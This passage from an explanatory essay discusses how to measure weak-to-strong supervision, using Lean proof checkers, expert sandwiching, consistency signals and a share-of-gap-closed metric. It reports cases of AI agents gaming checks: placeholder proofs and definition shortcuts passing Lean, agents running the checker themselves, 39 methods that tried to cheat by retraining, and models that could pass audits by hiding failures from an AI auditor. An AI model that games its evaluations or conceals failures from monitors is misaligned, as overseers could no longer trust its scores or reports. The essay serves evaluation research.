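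Lean's labels are much more reliable when a proof passes than when it fails. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had another AI model judge 99 proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. They then removed the kinds of failure that usually came from the Lean code, but in the two largest kinds they kept, the judge still considered 13 of 30 failed steps sound. A student might therefore score lower for correctly accepting such steps.

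A Lean proof shows only that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, so it is useful only if the statement means what people intended. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. In another case, an audit rejected 19 of 44 accepted proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. A simple search can find placeholders, but finding a bad definition takes someone who understands the problem.

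The same difficulty applies to software. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a way to turn programming problems into Lean tasks automatically, provided the formal specifications capture the intended behaviour. For a million lines of code, someone would have to define everything the program must never do. If the definition left out one kind of backdoor, a program containing it could pass.

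Tasks that machines can check may also be unusually easy to supervise. Developers can use the same checks as rewards in reinforcement learning, so a strong model may have practiced these tasks a lot before its weak supervisor labels anything. A high PGR would then resemble the results inflated by pretraining exposure, and might not carry over to tasks without a checker. If the method can run the checker itself, as the agents did on the coding task, the PGR doesn't measure weak supervision at all.

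Some questions get answered over time, without a machine to answer them. A forecast of next year's sales can be graded next year, so a student trained today on weak labels could be scored then. This works if the questions that get answered resemble those that don't. It works poorly for backdoors, because a program that has behaved well for a year may still contain one that nobody has triggered.

### Experts as the upper reference

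Burns and colleagues compare their experiment to "sandwiching", which they credit to Cotra (2021) and Bowman (2022). Sandwiching uses a model that knows more about a task than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model, and the experts judge how well they did. Because the supervisors are real people, sandwiching avoids the assumption that small models make human-like mistakes.

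Expert judgements replace the true labels here, so the experts' mistakes have the same effect as errors in an answer key. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and the student's mistakes are independent of the expert's. As the student's real accuracy rises from 90% to 100%, its agreement with the expert rises from 82% to 90%. Experts could therefore still measure progress beyond their own level, although a 10-point gain in accuracy would appear as an 8-point gain in agreement. But a model that has learned from expert writing may well share the experts' errors, in which case the mistakes would not be independent.

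Sandwiching also needs experts who can do the task, because they provide the upper reference. It can give useful evidence about whether a method works when non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are, but nobody could provide that reference for a system more capable than everyone.

### Consistency and disagreement

Burns and colleagues suggest three properties of good generalization that researchers may be able to measure without true labels. The student should disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong. The task should come naturally to the student, so that training doesn't have to change the student much. And the student's answers should be consistent with one another.

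The agents in the April experiment used a simple kind of consistency. If a student thinks response A is better than B, it should still think so when the two appear in the opposite order. One method measured this as

consistency = 1 − |p(A better) − (1 − p(B better))|

where the two probabilities come from the two orders. A student that gives A a 90% chance in one order and B a 20% chance in the other scores 0.9. A student that always gives the first response a 90% chance scores 0.2. The method rewarded answers that were both consistent and confident, and it reached a PGR of 0.93.

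Consistency can rule out some mistakes, but it doesn't show that a student's answers are correct. For example, a student that always preferred the longer response would be perfectly consistent. In the preference-shift study, the better response was the longer one in 59% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful but only 34% in RAIL, a dataset about harmless responses. That student would therefore do somewhat better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful and much worse than guessing on RAIL.

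Small changes to the model aren't proof of success either, because a student can stay close to its starting point simply by not learning the task. ANCHOR limits how much the model changes, and its good results give some support to the idea that small changes are a sign of success. But of the three strengths tested for this limit, the weakest gave the best or joint-best accuracy in all nine comparisons.

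A student's disagreement with its supervisor, like the misfit in the theorems described earlier, is a gain only if the student is more accurate. Some evidence suggests that a student can distinguish good supervision from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, a strong model learned how much weight to give each of several weak models, and it usually gave the most weight to the most accurate one, despite having no information about their accuracy.

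Researchers can test all these signals on tasks that have true labels. For example, they could rank 20 methods by consistency and by PGR, and check whether the two rankings match across many tasks. If the rankings matched, consistency would be a reasonable way to choose a method for a task without true labels. This assumes the rankings would also match on tasks that people can't grade, which is most likely to be false where a model has learned to imitate human judgement consistently.

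### Distance to a perfect score

Researchers can also replace the ceiling model with the highest score that a benchmark allows. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, did this in August 2026. Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each benchmark, they measured

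share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the new training, and a perfect score is 1. If training raises a model's score from 0.40 to 0.70, it closes half the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. If a ceiling model had scored 0.85, the same improvement would have closed two-thirds of the distance between the baseline and the ceiling.

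Using a perfect score as the ceiling requires no training, and the ceiling doesn't vary between runs. Starting from the model's own baseline also avoids giving a method credit for what the model could already do. This measure removes the need for a ceiling model, but the benchmark still needs correct answers or a reliable judge. It also assumes that a perfect score is possible and desirable, which isn't true if the benchmark's answers contain errors.

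For each behaviour, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. Shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.47 but a geometric mean of 0.34. If any share is zero or less, the overall score is zero, so a method can't make up for failing on one benchmark by doing very well on another. The same approach would suit weak-to-strong experiments, where averages and medians can hide a student that did worse than its supervisor.

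This experiment also protected its tests better than the one in April. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they couldn't work out individual answers from the score, and each behaviour had an extra benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, then ran an automated audit that had played no part in that choice. In the audit, one AI model invents situations that might provoke the behaviour, and an AI judge scores the conversation. The chosen methods reduced the behaviour in almost every comparison and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

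These results are better evidence of transfer than a single high score, but Chen and colleagues point out several limits. The headline scores on the visible benchmarks are too high because each is the best of roughly 150 methods per behaviour. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved attempts to cheat, mostly by retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier score. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The researchers' check for lost abilities missed these drops because it could only detect drops of about 11 to 13 points or more.

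In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The released model is a practical upper reference because it shows what the best available training has achieved. Like the benchmark scores, though, both audit scores depend on an AI auditor detecting bad behaviour, so either model would score well if it hid its failures from the auditor.

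### What to report beside the PGR

A report on a weak-to-strong method would be much easier to judge if it also gave:

- the supervisor's, student's and ceiling's scores on each dataset, with the size of the test and the variation between repeated runs, including repeated runs of the ceiling
- the strong model's score from prompting alone and after training without labels
- where the true labels came from, and an estimate of how many are wrong
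- how many methods and settings the researchers compared using true labels, and the winner's score on a dataset that played no part in the choice
- results on new kinds of data, with one ceiling trained on the original data and another on the new data
- any label-free signal that the researchers would use to choose a method, and how often it picked the method with the highest PGR
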